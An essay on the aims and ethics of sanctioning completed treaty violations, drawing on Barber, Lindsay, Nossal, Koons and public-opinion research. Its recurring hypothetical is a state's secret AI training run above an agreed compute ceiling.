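# Sanctions for Violations That Cannot Be Undone: Punishment, Condemnation and Deterrence

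## Completed violations and Barber's three kinds of objective

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance or travel that a state or group of states imposes on someone whose conduct it objects to. Murphy, in *The Development of Economic Sanctions in the Practice of the United Nations*, defines them as a prohibition on economic interaction with a state, an entity or an individual, without specifying their purpose. Scholars call the state or group that imposes a sanction the sender and the state that bears it the target. A target can also be a company, a charity or a single person, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Economic Sanctions* points out, but most treaty violators are states.

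In the familiar picture, a sender cuts off trade until the target meets a demand, then restores it, and the sanction succeeds if the target complies. Jones and Portela (2020), in *Evaluating the success of international sanctions*, complain that most researchers have argued over whether sanctions work without first asking what senders want from them. The familiar picture fits an army occupying a neighbour's land, because the army can withdraw. It fits badly for a completed violation, which is a breach whose main result already exists and which the violator cannot realistically undo by complying later. After Chinese troops killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, the United States, European countries and Japan imposed sanctions on China, but no concession from Beijing could have brought the dead back. The puzzle is what a sender can hope to gain by penalizing such a violation.

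### A training run that has already finished

Suppose a group of states agrees to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence model. One party secretly trains a model using far more than the limit, and the others find out only after the training has finished. The model is a very large file of numbers, which the violator can copy and hide from inspectors. The other parties can demand that the violator delete the model, but even if it says it has done so, nobody outside could be sure that no copy survives.

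If the others had learned of the plan a year earlier, they could have threatened to respond to the run with sanctions. Such a threat is an attempt at deterrence, which means keeping a state from doing something it has not yet done. Pressure to make a target stop or reverse something is called compellence, a word the American economist Thomas Schelling coined in the 1960s. Venteicher (2009), in *What Economic Sanctions Signal*, describes it as a general finding of international relations research that deterring is easier than compelling.

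Invented numbers illustrate one reason. Suppose the model is worth 100 to the violator, the run costs 40, and the threatened sanctions would do 80 worth of damage. Before the run, the violator expects a net gain of 60, which a certain penalty of 80 outweighs. Afterwards, the 40 is gone whatever happens, and deleting the model would mean giving up 100 to avoid 80, so the violator keeps it. Secrecy explains why the threat did not prevent the run. A state that gave itself an even chance of staying undiscovered would have counted the threat as 40 instead of 80, which is less than the 60 it expected to gain. Murphy's general condition is that sanctions can coerce only if the target thinks the harm they do outweighs what it gains from the conduct.

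Another weakness of the demand to delete is that such pressure works only if the senders lift it when the target complies, and here they cannot tell whether it has. A violator that destroyed every copy might remain under sanctions just like one that lied, so it has less reason to destroy anything. Pride also discourages deletion, because deleting a finished model amounts to a public confession, whereas a state that never starts a forbidden run can say that it never meant to.

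After such a violation, the violator still has to decide whether to use the model, share it or train a larger one. Other parties can make demands about these decisions, and some of the demands concern things inspectors could check, such as the activity of a known data centre. Other parties can also try to constrain the target, which means reducing what it is able to do without demanding anything of it. A ban on selling it advanced chips might slow its next run even if its leaders never changed their minds. Sanctions can also aim at specific deterrence, which discourages the same violator from offending again, and general deterrence, which discourages other states from offending at all. The other parties may also care about the ceiling as a norm, meaning a shared expectation about how states ought to behave, whether or not it is written into law. The ceiling is written down, but states may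 stop expecting each other to keep to it.

### Barber's scheme

In a 1979 article, "Economic Sanctions as a Policy Instrument", the political scientist James Barber sorted aims like these into primary, secondary and tertiary objectives. In a passage that Murphy quotes, he wrote that in each case "there appear at first sight to be clear objectives" concerning the conduct of the government under sanctions. Barber thought these were only part of what senders wanted. The wording that follows is his, as Jones and Portela quote it.

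Primary objectives concern the actions and behaviour of the target. Senders usually announce these objectives, and most people have them in mind when they ask whether a sanction worked. In the training case, the obvious primary objective is deletion of the model, which is now almost hopeless. Ending further runs or admitting inspectors would also count as primary objectives, and both remain possible. A completed violation therefore removes the demand that would matter most but leaves other primary objectives to pursue.

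Secondary objectives concern the government that imposes the sanction. It may want to prove that it is effective, to display "a willingness and capacity to act", or to head off criticism. Barber added, in another line that Murphy quotes, that it is "generally important for governments to be seen to be concerned and busy". Readers of Barber differ slightly on whose opinion matters. Jones and Portela treat the audience as domestic, while Caetano, Galego and Caleiro (2023), in *Sanctions Effectiveness*, summarize the category as the sender's international status. Barber's wording allows both readings, since a government can want to look capable both at home and abroad. A sender may, for example, have persuaded its own AI companies to accept the ceiling over their protests. If a rival then breaks the ceiling and gains by it, those companies will ask why they held back, and a government with no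 answer is in trouble whether or not the rival's model can be recovered.

Tertiary objectives concern the wider international order. Barber's examples are maintaining a "pattern of behaviour in international affairs" and supporting a particular international structure, such as the League of Nations. In the training case, the pattern is general observance of the ceiling, and the structure is the agreement itself, along with whatever body inspects and reports under it. The other parties are watching, and so perhaps are states that have not yet decided whether to join. North Korea's rocket launch of April 2009, which like a training run could not be undone, raised this kind of concern. Venteicher quotes John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the United Nations, who worried that day that a return to talks without sanctions would have implications for Iran "and other would-be proliferators".

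Barber claims that a sender can achieve secondary and tertiary objectives without achieving the primary one. Jones and Portela note that he did not work out in detail how the three are related, but the claim makes sense because each kind of objective has its own audience. Voters can judge their government by its response to a violation, and third states can draw conclusions from the consequences the violator faces, whether or not the violator gives in.

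### What Britain wanted from sanctions on Rhodesia

When Barber published his article, UN sanctions on Southern Rhodesia were in their thirteenth year. Southern Rhodesia was a British colony whose white-minority government unilaterally declared independence in November 1965. Britain responded with sanctions, and the UN Security Council imposed a trade embargo in 1966. According to Tostensen and Bull (2002), in *Are Smart Sanctions Feasible?*, this was one of only two times the Council ordered multilateral sanctions between 1945 and 1990. The embargo was at first a poor means of changing the government's conduct. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung studied its effects in 1967 and concluded that it had strengthened the regime. The economy adapted, people got used to hardship or found ways to profit from it, and the rulers used the embargo to rally their supporters.

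Jones and Portela argue that Britain persisted with sanctions to satisfy outraged African opinion and to forestall Soviet involvement, and never expected to compel a transition to majority rule. In Barber's terms, Britain's effective aims were secondary and tertiary. The African audience for the sanctions included a government with some financial leverage over Britain. Venteicher retells how Kenneth Kaunda, the president of neighbouring Zambia, feared the consequences of an unstable Rhodesia and wanted Britain to take a harder line. He used his country's sterling reserves to put pressure on the pound. Britain did not send troops, but it did increase its aid to Zambia.

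Murphy instead treats the Rhodesian sanctions as clearly coercive, because the Security Council imposed them to end illegal white rule, kept them in place until the regime changed, and then lifted them. This conflicts with Jones and Portela's reading less than it seems to, since a government can demand a result it does not expect to get. Murphy describes the purpose of the UN measures, which the resolutions and the eventual lifting both support. Jones and Portela describe what the British government privately expected. They cite no document for this, so their account of British motives is best taken as a plausible interpretation.

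Rhodesia supports Barber's claim that sanctions can achieve one objective while failing at another, but it was not a completed violation. The regime could have withdrawn its declaration at any time between 1965 and 1979, and white rule eventually gave way. The training case is harder because the main demand has almost no chance of being met at the start, and its chances do not improve with time. The sender therefore has to justify sanctions almost entirely by aims that were only part of the case for them in Rhodesia.

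There are also limits on how independent secondary and tertiary success can be of what happens to the target. Barber held that sanctions fulfil some of their functions almost automatically. A government can answer its critics at home, for example, as soon as it announces the measures. For many other secondary and tertiary aims, he thought it impossible to assess success at all. This makes sanctions awkward to evaluate, since some aims can hardly fail and others cannot be checked. Jones and Portela warn that if merely imposing a sanction counts as success, defenders of sanctions can always find some goal that a failed policy has met. A token ban on the violator's officials, announced within a week of the discovery, might quiet criticism at home and do nothing for the ceiling.

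The objectives can also conflict. Leaders who believe that a sender is playing to its own voters will doubt that compliance would bring relief, as Jones and Portela observe, so they have less reason to comply. This is a real drawback of pursuing secondary aims when the violation can still be reversed. It matters less after a completed violation, because less compliance is possible, although it could still weaken a demand for inspections.

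### Whether aims toward the target come first

Barber's numbering suggests a ranking, with the target's behaviour at the top. Jones and Portela object that nothing justifies this ranking, and quote Margaret Doxey, a longtime scholar of sanctions, who says a fixed ranking "suggests a hierarchy not always borne out in practice". They prefer to speak of target-related, sender-related and system-related goals. In their examples, members of the European Community imposed sanctions on Argentina during the Falklands War chiefly to align themselves with Britain, and Soviet sanctions against Yugoslavia, a case Barber himself discussed, were largely meant to hold the Soviet bloc together.

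The economist Gary Clyde Hufbauer goes further. He maintains in an encyclopedia entry on sanctions that Western measures against South Africa, and those against China after Tiananmen, served mainly to satisfy domestic constituencies, to make a moral and historical statement, and to warn future offenders. He writes that the effect on the target country was "almost secondary". Another version of the entry, on the economics site Econlib, makes the same point with Burma in place of China. The Cato Institute's *Economic Sanctions*, which counted American foreign policy sanctions against 27 countries in April 1988, concludes that their chief purpose is to send signals. These are confident claims about motives, which are hard to establish. The effect on South Africa was surely not secondary to supporters of sanctions like Ronald Dellums, a former American congressman whom Murphy quotes, who believed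 that they had contributed significantly to the end of apartheid.

Some scholars doubt that symbolic aims explain much. Daniel Drezner, relying on three earlier studies, called the evidence for them "weak at best and insignificant at worst". Murphy replies that Drezner looks for a single, visible motive, when senders often have several and do not advertise them all. Murphy adds that Drezner leaves out sanctions by international organizations, which carry more symbolic weight because many states have agreed to them. The reply is fair, but motives that senders do not advertise are hard to test. Jones and Portela acknowledge this, saying that scholars can only interpret the goals of a sanctions policy from its context.

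The dispute about ranking matters less for completed violations, because the outcome the sender would have liked most is usually out of reach. Barber's labels do no harm as long as "primary" means only that an aim concerns the target, and "tertiary" is not taken to mean third in importance. After a secret training run, for example, the other parties may well care most about the future of the agreement.

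### Later lists, and the aim they leave out

In 1986 James Lindsay, an American political scientist, divided the aims of sanctions more finely, into compliance, subversion, deterrence, international symbolism and domestic symbolism. Compliance means getting the target to change its conduct. Subversion means bringing down its leaders or system of government, and deterrence here means discouraging the target from repeating the act. The two kinds of symbolism address audiences abroad and at home. Lindsay's list is more useful here than Barber's because it separates undoing an act from not repeating it. Barber's primary category covers both, but after a finished training run, undoing the act is nearly hopeless, while preventing another is still possible. Lindsay also tried harder than Barber to measure success. He tried to judge how far sanctions had achieved each of the five aims, and Jones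 and Portela report that he looked, for instance, at whether American presidential candidates became more popular after sanctions came in.

More recent work tends to say that sanctions can coerce, constrain or signal, the terms Giumelli (2010) uses in *Bringing Effectiveness into the Debate*, a study of European Union measures. In *How and when do sanctions work?*, Biersteker and van Bergeijk explain that a sender with little chance of changing the target's mind can still constrain it, by raising the cost of its activities or forcing it into expensive changes of strategy and supply. The sender can also signal to the target, or to others who might be tempted to adopt the same policy, and this can help to state and reinforce a norm. Biersteker and van Bergeijk conclude that a sanction that fails to coerce is not necessarily a failed policy, and their figures show constraining and signalling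 succeeding more often than coercing.

The three verbs are especially useful because they treat constraint as a separate purpose. Barber and Lindsay focused mostly on what the target decides, but a chip embargo can constrain the target whatever it decides. Giumelli sensibly suggests measuring constraint by how much later something happens than it otherwise would have. If the violator in the training case needs two extra years to train its next model, the senders have gained two years, even though the violator still has the first model. Not everyone would count this as a sanction in the strict sense. Venteicher excludes cases in which a sender only wants to weaken an adversary before a fight, and calls them economic warfare. There is no sharp line between economic warfare and constraint, and a target is unlikely to notice the difference.

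One measure often serves several purposes. Biersteker and van Bergeijk give the example of an asset freeze on someone who finances a terrorist group, which may both push that person to stop paying and leave the group with less money. The table compares the three schemes. Some placings are matters of judgement, particularly for constraint, which Barber did not treat separately.

| What the sender wants | Barber | Lindsay | Later division |
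|---|---|---|---|
| The target stops or reverses the act | Primary | Compliance | Coerce |
| The target's government falls | Primary | Subversion | Coerce |
| The target is less able to act | Primary, read broadly | No separate aim | Constrain |
| The target does not repeat the act | Primary | Deterrence | Coerce or signal |
| Critics at home are satisfied | Secondary | Domestic symbolism | Signal |
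| Other states take warning, and the rule stands | Tertiary | International symbolism | Signal |
| The wrongdoer suffers what it deserves | None | None | None |

The last row is retribution, which is harm that a sender imposes because a wrong was done and is thought to deserve it, whatever the consequences. None of the three schemes includes it, which is odd because scholars of sanctions have known about the idea from the start. Galtung wrote in 1967 that sanctions might aim "to punish the receivers by depriving them of some value", and he measured the deprivation separately from any compliance. Murphy lists punishment beside coercion and symbolism, and gives what he considers a pure example, the reparations that the Treaty of Versailles demanded from Germany after the First World War. The example is imperfect because reparations also compensate people for their losses, but the conduct in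 question had ended, so there was nothing left to coerce. Even so, Nossal (1989), in *International Sanctions as International Punishment*, found that the literature tended to overlook punishment or dismiss it outright.

Giving a wrongdoer its due is different from signalling to others, although a penalty usually does both. Suppose that the other parties quietly arranged for the violator to lose a large sum of money, and that nobody outside a few offices ever learned why. The penalty would not reassure voters or warn third states, but it could still satisfy someone who thought that the violator deserved to end up worse off for what it did.

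## Sanctions as deserved punishment

Nossal, a Canadian political scientist, argued that governments often punish because they think a wrongdoer deserves it. He thought this helped to explain why they kept imposing sanctions even though most scholars had concluded by the 1980s that sanctions do not work. The American political scientist David Baldwin had replied that sanctions do work, because they serve several rational purposes besides compliance. Nossal added another purpose, deserved punishment, which he did not consider rational in Baldwin's sense.

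### Why repayment always works

Nossal begins with the Latin word *sanctio*, which meant the penalty for breaking a law, particularly for violating something sacred. He concludes that a sanction, properly speaking, responds to an act the sender considers wrong. A government that restricts imports to win a better trade deal is applying economic pressure, but it imposes a sanction only if it believes the target has violated moral norms. Here Nossal borrows from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who distinguished a penalty, such as a parking fine, from a punishment, which also condemns the act.

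The sender's view of the act is what matters, and senders can be selective. When a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and killed 269 people, many Western leaders called it murder and thought it deserved sanctions. Five years later an American cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290. Most people in the West called that a tragic accident, and Iran found no international support for sanctions on the United States. In Nossal's text, the sender must think that the target has broken a moral norm, though the sender may be mistaken or hypocritical. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves out this condition and takes him to mean that a "wrong" need only displease the sender, so that a mafia boss can punish an informer.

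Nossal then uses domestic law to distinguish three purposes of punishment. The first is to compel, as when a judge jails a witness until she answers a question. The second is to prevent, as when a court fines a thief so that he or others will not steal in future. The third is retribution, where a court punishes simply because the offender could have acted otherwise and chose to do wrong. Some retributivists say that offenders should suffer because they broke a law, others that an evil act calls for an evil in return, and still others that a community that leaves a wicked act unpunished endorses it.

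Compulsion and prevention are meant to affect what the offender does next, so they can fail: the witness may stay silent and the thief may steal again. Retribution is only a response to a past act and requires nothing from the offender except suffering, so Nossal says it works whenever the punishment hurts. The same holds for sanctions that a government imposes as retribution, and he adds that no analyst denies that sanctions hurt the target in some way.

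The downing of the Korean airliner shows why this account suits completed violations. No sanction could bring the passengers back, and Nossal thought a second such incident highly unlikely. Compulsion and specific deterrence therefore explain little of why Western governments still wanted to penalize Moscow.

### Anger, cruelty and punishment for its own sake

Other scholars had noticed this motive and dismissed it. Klaus Knorr, who wrote on economic power, thought that American measures against India in January 1972 came from a "petulant desire to punish and rebuke New Delhi". In his study of Rhodesia, Galtung said that people who punish with little hope of compliance have made punishment a goal in itself, but he did not discuss it further. Baldwin objected to the suggestion that American sanctions, after failing to bring down Fidel Castro, were mainly meant to punish his government. He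 said that "pure, unadulterated sadism" is rarely a goal of foreign policy.

Nossal answers each of them. Anger often follows a wrong, but people hand out most punishments calmly. A sadist wants the pleasure of causing pain and does not care whether the victim has done anything, whereas punishment always responds to a supposed wrong. If it were sadistic to punish without gaining compliance, Nossal points out, a librarian who kept fining a borrower for refusing to return a book would be a sadist. He dismisses the phrase "punishment for its own sake" as nonsense, because people punish for a past act and with some connected end in mind.

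Nossal's answer about sadism is convincing, but his answer about punishment for its own sake is weaker. He says the purpose of retribution is to make the offender suffer for the offence, which is close to what his opponents meant. The encyclopedia even describes his view with the phrase he rejects. He could have accepted the phrase, since people can rationally value many things for their own sake, and retributivists count justice among them. Retribution differs from cruelty because it applies only to the guilty and only in proportion to the wrong. Nossal calls retributive reasoning "minimally rational" but says that nobody can justify it normatively, so he explains why governments punish without arguing that they should.

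### The sanctions after the invasion of Afghanistan

Nossal's main case is the American response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. President Jimmy Carter's measures included a grain embargo and a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Soviet troops stayed, and Hufbauer and his co-author Jeffrey Schott rated the sanctions an outright failure. Their rating assumes that Carter meant to force a withdrawal, which Nossal questions.

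There is some evidence that the sanctions were meant to compel the Soviet Union to withdraw from Afghanistan. On 11 January 1980 Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said that it would face heavy consequences "as long as their troops remain in Afghanistan". But Vance was pessimistic about a withdrawal by mid-February, Carter's deadline for avoiding an Olympic boycott. The sanctions did too little economic harm to force a withdrawal, and a public ultimatum made it humiliating for Soviet leaders to give way. Nossal finds little sign that anyone in the administration seriously expected them to.

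The evidence for deterrence is better. Carter warned on 4 January that the invasion threatened Iran and Pakistan, and called unopposed aggression "a contagious disease". The day before, he wrote in his diary that there would be more invasions or subversion unless the Soviets found this one counterproductive. Nossal accepts that officials talked about deterring Moscow, but doubts that they relied on sanctions to do it. Some of them openly questioned whether the measures would deter anything. Later in January, the Carter Doctrine provided a much stronger deterrent by threatening military force against any comparable Soviet move on the Persian Gulf.

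He sees almost no evidence that Carter wanted to warn other states, and notes that the president had responded inconsistently when Vietnam, China and Tanzania invaded their neighbours. But he also quotes Donald McHenry, the American representative at the UN, who told the Security Council on 6 January that "no state will be safe against a larger and more powerful neighbor" if other countries seemed to condone the invasion. That sounds like a concern about invasions in general, which counts against his view.

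Nossal cites statements by American officials as evidence of retribution. Carter said on 4 January that the world could not let the Soviet Union "commit this act with impunity". Vance said on 15 January that the Soviets had made a calculated decision and were "going to have to pay the price for it". On 23 January Carter said that verbal condemnation was not enough and that the Soviets must pay "a concrete price". In his memoirs he recalled being determined "to make them pay for their unwarranted aggression". Nossal infers from the tone of these remarks that American leaders would have wanted to harm the Soviet Union even if it had given way.

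Talk of a price fits all three motives. Vance used it on 11 January about troops who could still leave, and deterrence also requires sanctions to hurt the offender. Carter's remark about impunity comes from the same speech in which he called unopposed aggression a contagious disease. The strongest evidence for punishment comes from Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, who said on 6 January that the sanctions would last long enough for the Soviet Union to incur "some cost", and that there was no set time for lifting them. He tied their length to the harm they did and didn't mention troops. But he was also drawing a lesson from an earlier crisis over Czechoslovakia about how firm a response should be, so he may have been thinking of future crises as well.

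The argument is also weak on the size of the harm. Nossal says that the sanctions hurt too little to compel or deter, but he describes retribution as an evil of "some equivalence" to the offence, and a grain embargo is hardly equivalent to an invasion. He admits that his case is only suggestive, because officials filter their moral reactions before they speak in public. They may well do so, but that makes the retributive reading hard to refute. The record supports the modest conclusion that the wish to punish Moscow was one motive among several.

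### How much harm is enough

If every sanction that hurts the violator counts as effective retribution, the aim of retribution cannot help a government choose between sanctions. In the invented numbers used earlier, the violator gained 60 from its secret run. A penalty of 10 would count as effective retribution, although it would leave the violator 50 better off than if it had obeyed. Margaret Doxey observed that policymakers often protect themselves from accusations of failure by saying that they had meant to punish all along.

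Retribution is a better guide when it includes proportion. A penalty can then be wrong because it is too light, too heavy, or imposed on someone who did nothing wrong. In *The Justice of Punitive Wars*, Koons (2026) defends a much more drastic measure than sanctions, provided the punishment is proportionate. He argues that an international treaty organization can have a just cause for war against a member that refuses punishment for a serious injustice. The punishment consists of the terms that the war forces the offender to accept, such as reparations or loss of territory, and these must be proportionate to the wrong.

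It is hard to say what penalty would be proportionate for a secret training run. A penalty of 60 would cancel the violator's gain, but that alone would not be punishment, just as a burglar who only returns the loot has not yet been punished. Anything beyond 60 depends on how bad the act was, which might be judged by the danger it created for others, the seriousness of the broken promise or the deceit involved in hiding the run. These standards could lead to very different sums.

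Desert also leaves open how much a sender should sacrifice to see justice done. Jeff McMahan, a philosopher of war who commented on Koons's article as its editor, doubts that retribution alone could ever justify the harm that modern war does to civilians. Koons replies that if retribution is good in itself, it is plausibly among the greatest goods, and worth risking many lives for. He suspects that earlier Christian thinkers undervalued it because they expected God to deliver full justice at the Last Judgment. This will persuade only readers who already rank retribution very high. Koons's own example of a finished crime relies on deterrence instead. He imagines a country that has murdered every member of a neighbour's ethnic minority and has no reason to attack again. He says the neighbour must still punish it, because another country would otherwise murder a second minority.

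### Punishment without a common authority

Thomas Hobbes would have denied that sanctions between states are punishment. In *Leviathan* he defined punishment as an evil that a public authority inflicts on someone for breaking the law, and he called other harms acts of hostility. States have no common sovereign, so by his definition the harms they inflict on one another can only be acts of hostility. Nossal prefers the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius's definition of punishment as an evil that someone suffers for having done evil. Nossal also points to the League of Nations, whose Covenant laid down rules and penalties and gave the world something close to a public authority.

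Grotius's definition allows officials to think of themselves as punishing, but it does not give them the right to punish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many theorists think that a legitimate authority must be impartial and have the consent of those under it. A state normally has neither impartiality towards another state nor its consent, so its punishments look like vigilante justice. International law also bars states from using countermeasures, which would be unlawful if they were not responses to a breach, as punishment. The UN Security Council has a better claim to authority. Nossal later told Canada's parliament that punishment has the greatest symbolic effect when it comes from the UN (openparliament.ca). But the Council's five permanent members can each veto any action, and the legal scholar Lori Damrosch found that their interests were a better guide to who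 faces sanctions than the violations themselves.

A violator is still guilty when others go unpunished, just as a speeding driver has little reason to complain that the police let another driver go. But excusing its friends weakens a sender's claim to be doing justice. Inconsistency matters less when a sender imposes a chip embargo only to slow the target down, because it isn't claiming to do justice.

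Koons thinks a treaty organization can be impartial enough if no single state dominates it, and that its members can agree in advance to accept its judgments. He also argues that victims can sometimes judge fairly. If they could not, a state would have no right to punish traitors, or pirates who attack its citizens. And if injured states could not restrain their anger, wars of self-defence would be just as suspect as punitive ones. An AI agreement could secure its members' consent by writing penalties into the treaty. Impartiality would be harder to secure if only a few states could train the most advanced models, because the violator's judges would also be its main competitors.

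Another reply is that many sanctions need no authority over the target. As the encyclopedia explains, a sender that restricts trade is legally giving orders to its own citizens, and refusing to do business with someone takes less authority than imprisoning him. The philosopher Noam Zohar goes further and argues that states have a duty to withhold goods if supplying them would make the states accomplices in human rights abuses. On this "clean hands" view, other parties could refuse to sell chips to a state that had broken the ceiling, just to avoid helping it do so again. The reply works for withheld trade but not for seizing the target's assets, which takes away something the target already owns.

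### Guilty states and innocent citizens

Even a sender with the right to punish a state may hurt people who did nothing wrong. UNICEF estimated that the UN sanctions on Iraq led to the deaths of 500,000 children under five, though later researchers have disputed the figure. Most writers on ethics accept that it is wrong to punish the innocent, and the encyclopedia concludes that sanctions against a whole population are plainly wrong if meant as punishment. Theorists who apply the rules of just war to sanctions also don't recognize punishment as a just cause.

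Some writers would allow harm to innocent people for other purposes, but their exceptions do not fit a completed violation well, because there may be nothing left to stop or restore. Damrosch accepts such harm when a sanction is meant to prevent or stop something as grave as genocide. Drew Christiansen and Gerard Powers would let senders make daily life worse for civilians to restore the more basic rights of others, provided that health and survival are not at risk.

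Christiansen and Powers also argue that citizens can share the blame for what their government does. They thought white South Africans bore some responsibility for apartheid and were therefore legitimate targets. But almost every population includes opponents of the policy, and every population includes children. Foran (2009), in *Why Human Rights Confuse the Sanctions Debate*, finds that the purposes of UN sanctions largely match those of criminal punishment, but that the burden falls mostly on poor people in undemocratic states. These people have little influence over their rulers, and Foran thinks they could almost never be collectively responsible for what their rulers do. Citizens would have an even better excuse if the violation were a secret training run, because they could not oppose something they did not know about.

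Koons tries to avoid the problem by making the state itself the guilty party. He imagines a state in which three officials vote separately on whether some foreign settlers flew their own country's flag, whether flying it is treason, and whether traitors should die. Each official votes no on a different question and yes on the other two. Every proposal therefore passes by two votes to one, and the settlers are executed although none of the officials supported executing them. The wrong seems to belong to the state and to no individual in it. Koons draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who proved that under certain conditions no voting procedure can reliably turn the consistent judgments of individuals into a consistent group judgment.

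The example shows that a state can be responsible for something that no individual chose. But particular leaders order most treaty violations. Koons answers that a group can still be guilty when individuals are guilty too, and that outsiders often cannot find out who knew what. The second point applies well to a secret training run, since officials, engineers and company managers might all blame one another.

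Koons then argues that punishing a group is different from punishing its members. A baseball team that cheats may lose its championships, and the players lose something they had only as members of the team. Likewise, a treaty organization could fine a state's treasury and use some of the money to compensate innocent citizens. Koons compares any remaining harm to those citizens to what a prisoner's family suffers. This is a reasonable defence of fines, or of suspending a state's vote in the body that runs an agreement, but a poor one of a general embargo, which harms ordinary people directly and may hardly touch the leaders. It is also a poor defence of one measure Koons would allow, the dismantling of public infrastructure, which people depend on whatever they think of their government. Freezing the assets of the officials who ordered a violation avoids much of this difficulty, if other states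 can identify those officials.

### Whether citizens want retribution

If Nossal is right about leaders' motives, voters may share them. Liberman (2013), in *Retributive Support for International Punishment and Torture*, asked American undergraduates whether they believed in retributive punishment and how they would respond to states that had behaved badly, including one that was acquiring nuclear weapons. Students who endorsed retribution were more likely to favour punishing such states, even after Liberman controlled for party, ideology, security values and beliefs about whether force works. This correlation cannot show that one attitude caused the other.

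Deaths seem to matter a great deal to whether people want retribution. Good Authority, a political science site, describes another experiment by Liberman, in which some respondents read only about attacks on American forces and others also learned that people had died. Belief in retribution increased support for military action only among those who knew of the deaths. The site also reports an experiment by Rachel Stein on drone strikes. The prospect of civilian casualties cut support by about 42 points among less vengeful respondents, but by only 11 points among more vengeful ones, a drop that was not statistically significant. Both experiments concerned military force, and people may feel differently about sanctions. Even so, the experiments suggest that a secret training run that killed nobody might arouse little desire for retribution. But in an experiment in *Just business?*, Americans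 readily condemned a fictional state on moral grounds for developing nuclear weapons, so a dangerous capability may be enough to provoke blame.

Research on sanctions themselves gives more support to forward-looking motives. In *Sanction Consequences and Citizen Support*, Heinrich, Kobayashi and Peterson (2017) showed Americans recruited through an online marketplace three hypothetical cases in which the United States proposed sanctions. They randomly varied the offence (an invasion or a crackdown on a minority), the cost to the target, the number of American jobs lost and the likely effects on the target and on other states. Support rose substantially when people expected the sanctions to deter the target from repeating the act.

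People care who suffers from sanctions. In *Public support for economic sanctions*, McLean and Roblyer (2017) found that respondents were less likely to support sanctions that caused the public a lot of pain, and preferred measures that shifted the damage to leaders. Arı and Sonmez (2021) asked people to compare pairs of sanctions against human rights abusers and found the same preference for punishing leaders. Their respondents minded collective punishment less if most of the target's population supported the abuses. This looks like a judgement about desert, because people who approve of the abuses are more to blame for them.

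*Conditional Humanitarianism* (Bondeli, Mares and Pike, 2024) asked 2,007 Germans how much more they would pay for energy to support various sanctions on Russia. Measures against the Russian elite, such as expropriating their foreign assets, consistently raised support. Hurting vulnerable Russians lowered it, unless the same package also hit the elite. The researchers explain that people believe only pressure on the elite can change an autocracy's policy, so they see other suffering as pointless without it. Retribution could explain why respondents wanted to hit the elite, but it does not explain why hurting vulnerable people became more acceptable when the elite suffered too.

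Moral motives for sanctions may also weaken as the sanctions become more expensive. In surveys from 2022 and 2026, Musgrave found that people would pay substantially more for sanctions that were likely to succeed, and that support fell as the cost rose. In the 2022 survey, respondents offered fewer moral arguments for sanctions when the price was higher. A government that punished a finished violation on principle might therefore have public support only while the sanctions were cheap.

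Experiments on individuals also raise doubt about whether harm alone satisfies people who punish. Molnar reports very little evidence that people simply want wrongdoers to suffer. Participants who would otherwise have punished harshly chose milder punishments if they could tell the wrongdoer the reason for the punishment, and a wish to improve the wrongdoer's future behaviour did not explain this. If governments and voters are similar, few would be satisfied by a financial loss that the violator never connected with its offence.

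## Sanctions as public condemnation and support for a norm

When governments announce sanctions, they usually explain what the target did wrong, so the measures condemn the act as well as harming whoever committed it. Scholars call this the expressive function of sanctions, but they have meant different things by the term. Nossal points out that Galtung alone used "expressive" in two ways. In a 1959 article on pacifism, Galtung contrasted instrumental behaviour, which helps to resolve a conflict, with expressive behaviour, which releases the tension the conflict created. Ministers who cut off trade because they were furious and wanted to do something would be acting expressively in this sense, whether or not anyone noticed. In his 1967 study of Rhodesia, he wrote instead that the expressive function of sanctions was to send a "clear signal to everyone" that the sender disapproved, which works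 only if other people notice.

Penalizing a breach may also be part of treating a rule as binding, which neither meaning covers. If a whole football stadium sees a defender handle the ball, a referee who awards a penalty kick tells the crowd nothing new. But if referees stopped responding to handball, players would soon be playing a game in which handling was allowed, even if the rulebook still prohibited it. Likewise, the parties to an AI agreement might penalize a secret training run because ignoring it would mean that they no longer treated the ceiling as a rule. This aim differs from informing other states, although one penalty can serve both.

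Vogt (2021), in *The Natural Meaning of Crime and Punishment*, describes this kind of meaning with an idea from the philosopher Paul Grice. Smoke means fire even if nobody is trying to communicate. Vogt argues that crime likewise means a denial of freedom and punishment means an affirmation of it, though he offers this as an ideal theory and thinks most countries' criminal justice falls short of it. In the AI case, years of indifference to a breach would mean that the parties had given up the ceiling, even if they all insisted they had not.

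Bagnoli (2025) argues in *The sanctioner's dilemma* that rules do not get their authority from sanctions. Drawing on Kant, she holds that reason requires everyone to respect human rights, even before any institution enforces them. This is plausible for human rights but less so for a ceiling on computing power, because no particular number binds anyone until states agree on it. A state may have a moral duty to keep its promise, but whether the ceiling remains a norm depends on how states behave.

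### What a penalty for a training run would express

Feinberg, whose distinction between penalties and punishments Nossal borrowed, held that punishment is a conventional way of expressing resentment and disapproval. In *Punishment as Language*, Primoratz (1989) summarizes four things that Feinberg said a community can do by punishing: disavow the crime, refuse to acquiesce in it, vindicate the broken law, and clear other people of suspicion by blaming the culprit. Some of these apply to a finished training run better than others.

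Feinberg illustrated disavowal with a pilot who fires on another country's aircraft over international waters. By punishing the pilot, his government can show that it does not condone the attack. Disavowal is therefore mainly available to those who might otherwise seem responsible. If a company carried out a run above the ceiling without permission, its government could disavow the run by punishing the company. If the government ordered the run itself, the other parties have little to disavow, unless their own firms supplied the chips.

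Refusing to acquiesce fits the case better. Suppose the other parties learn of the run just before a planned research exchange with the violator. If they go ahead as usual, they will appear to accept the run, and if they carry on this way for a few years, they will have accepted it in fact. Postponing the exchange is a modest way to refuse that acceptance.

A breach also leaves it unclear whether the ceiling still applies. By penalizing the run, the parties treat the ceiling as a rule in force, which is what Feinberg meant by vindicating the law. They also have to keep observing it themselves, because a party that punished the violator while starting its own forbidden run would not vindicate the rule.

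A penalty adds least when the aim is to clear others of suspicion. If inspectors had suspected three states before the evidence pointed to one, publicly blaming that state would clear the other two, but a published inspection report could do the same without a penalty.

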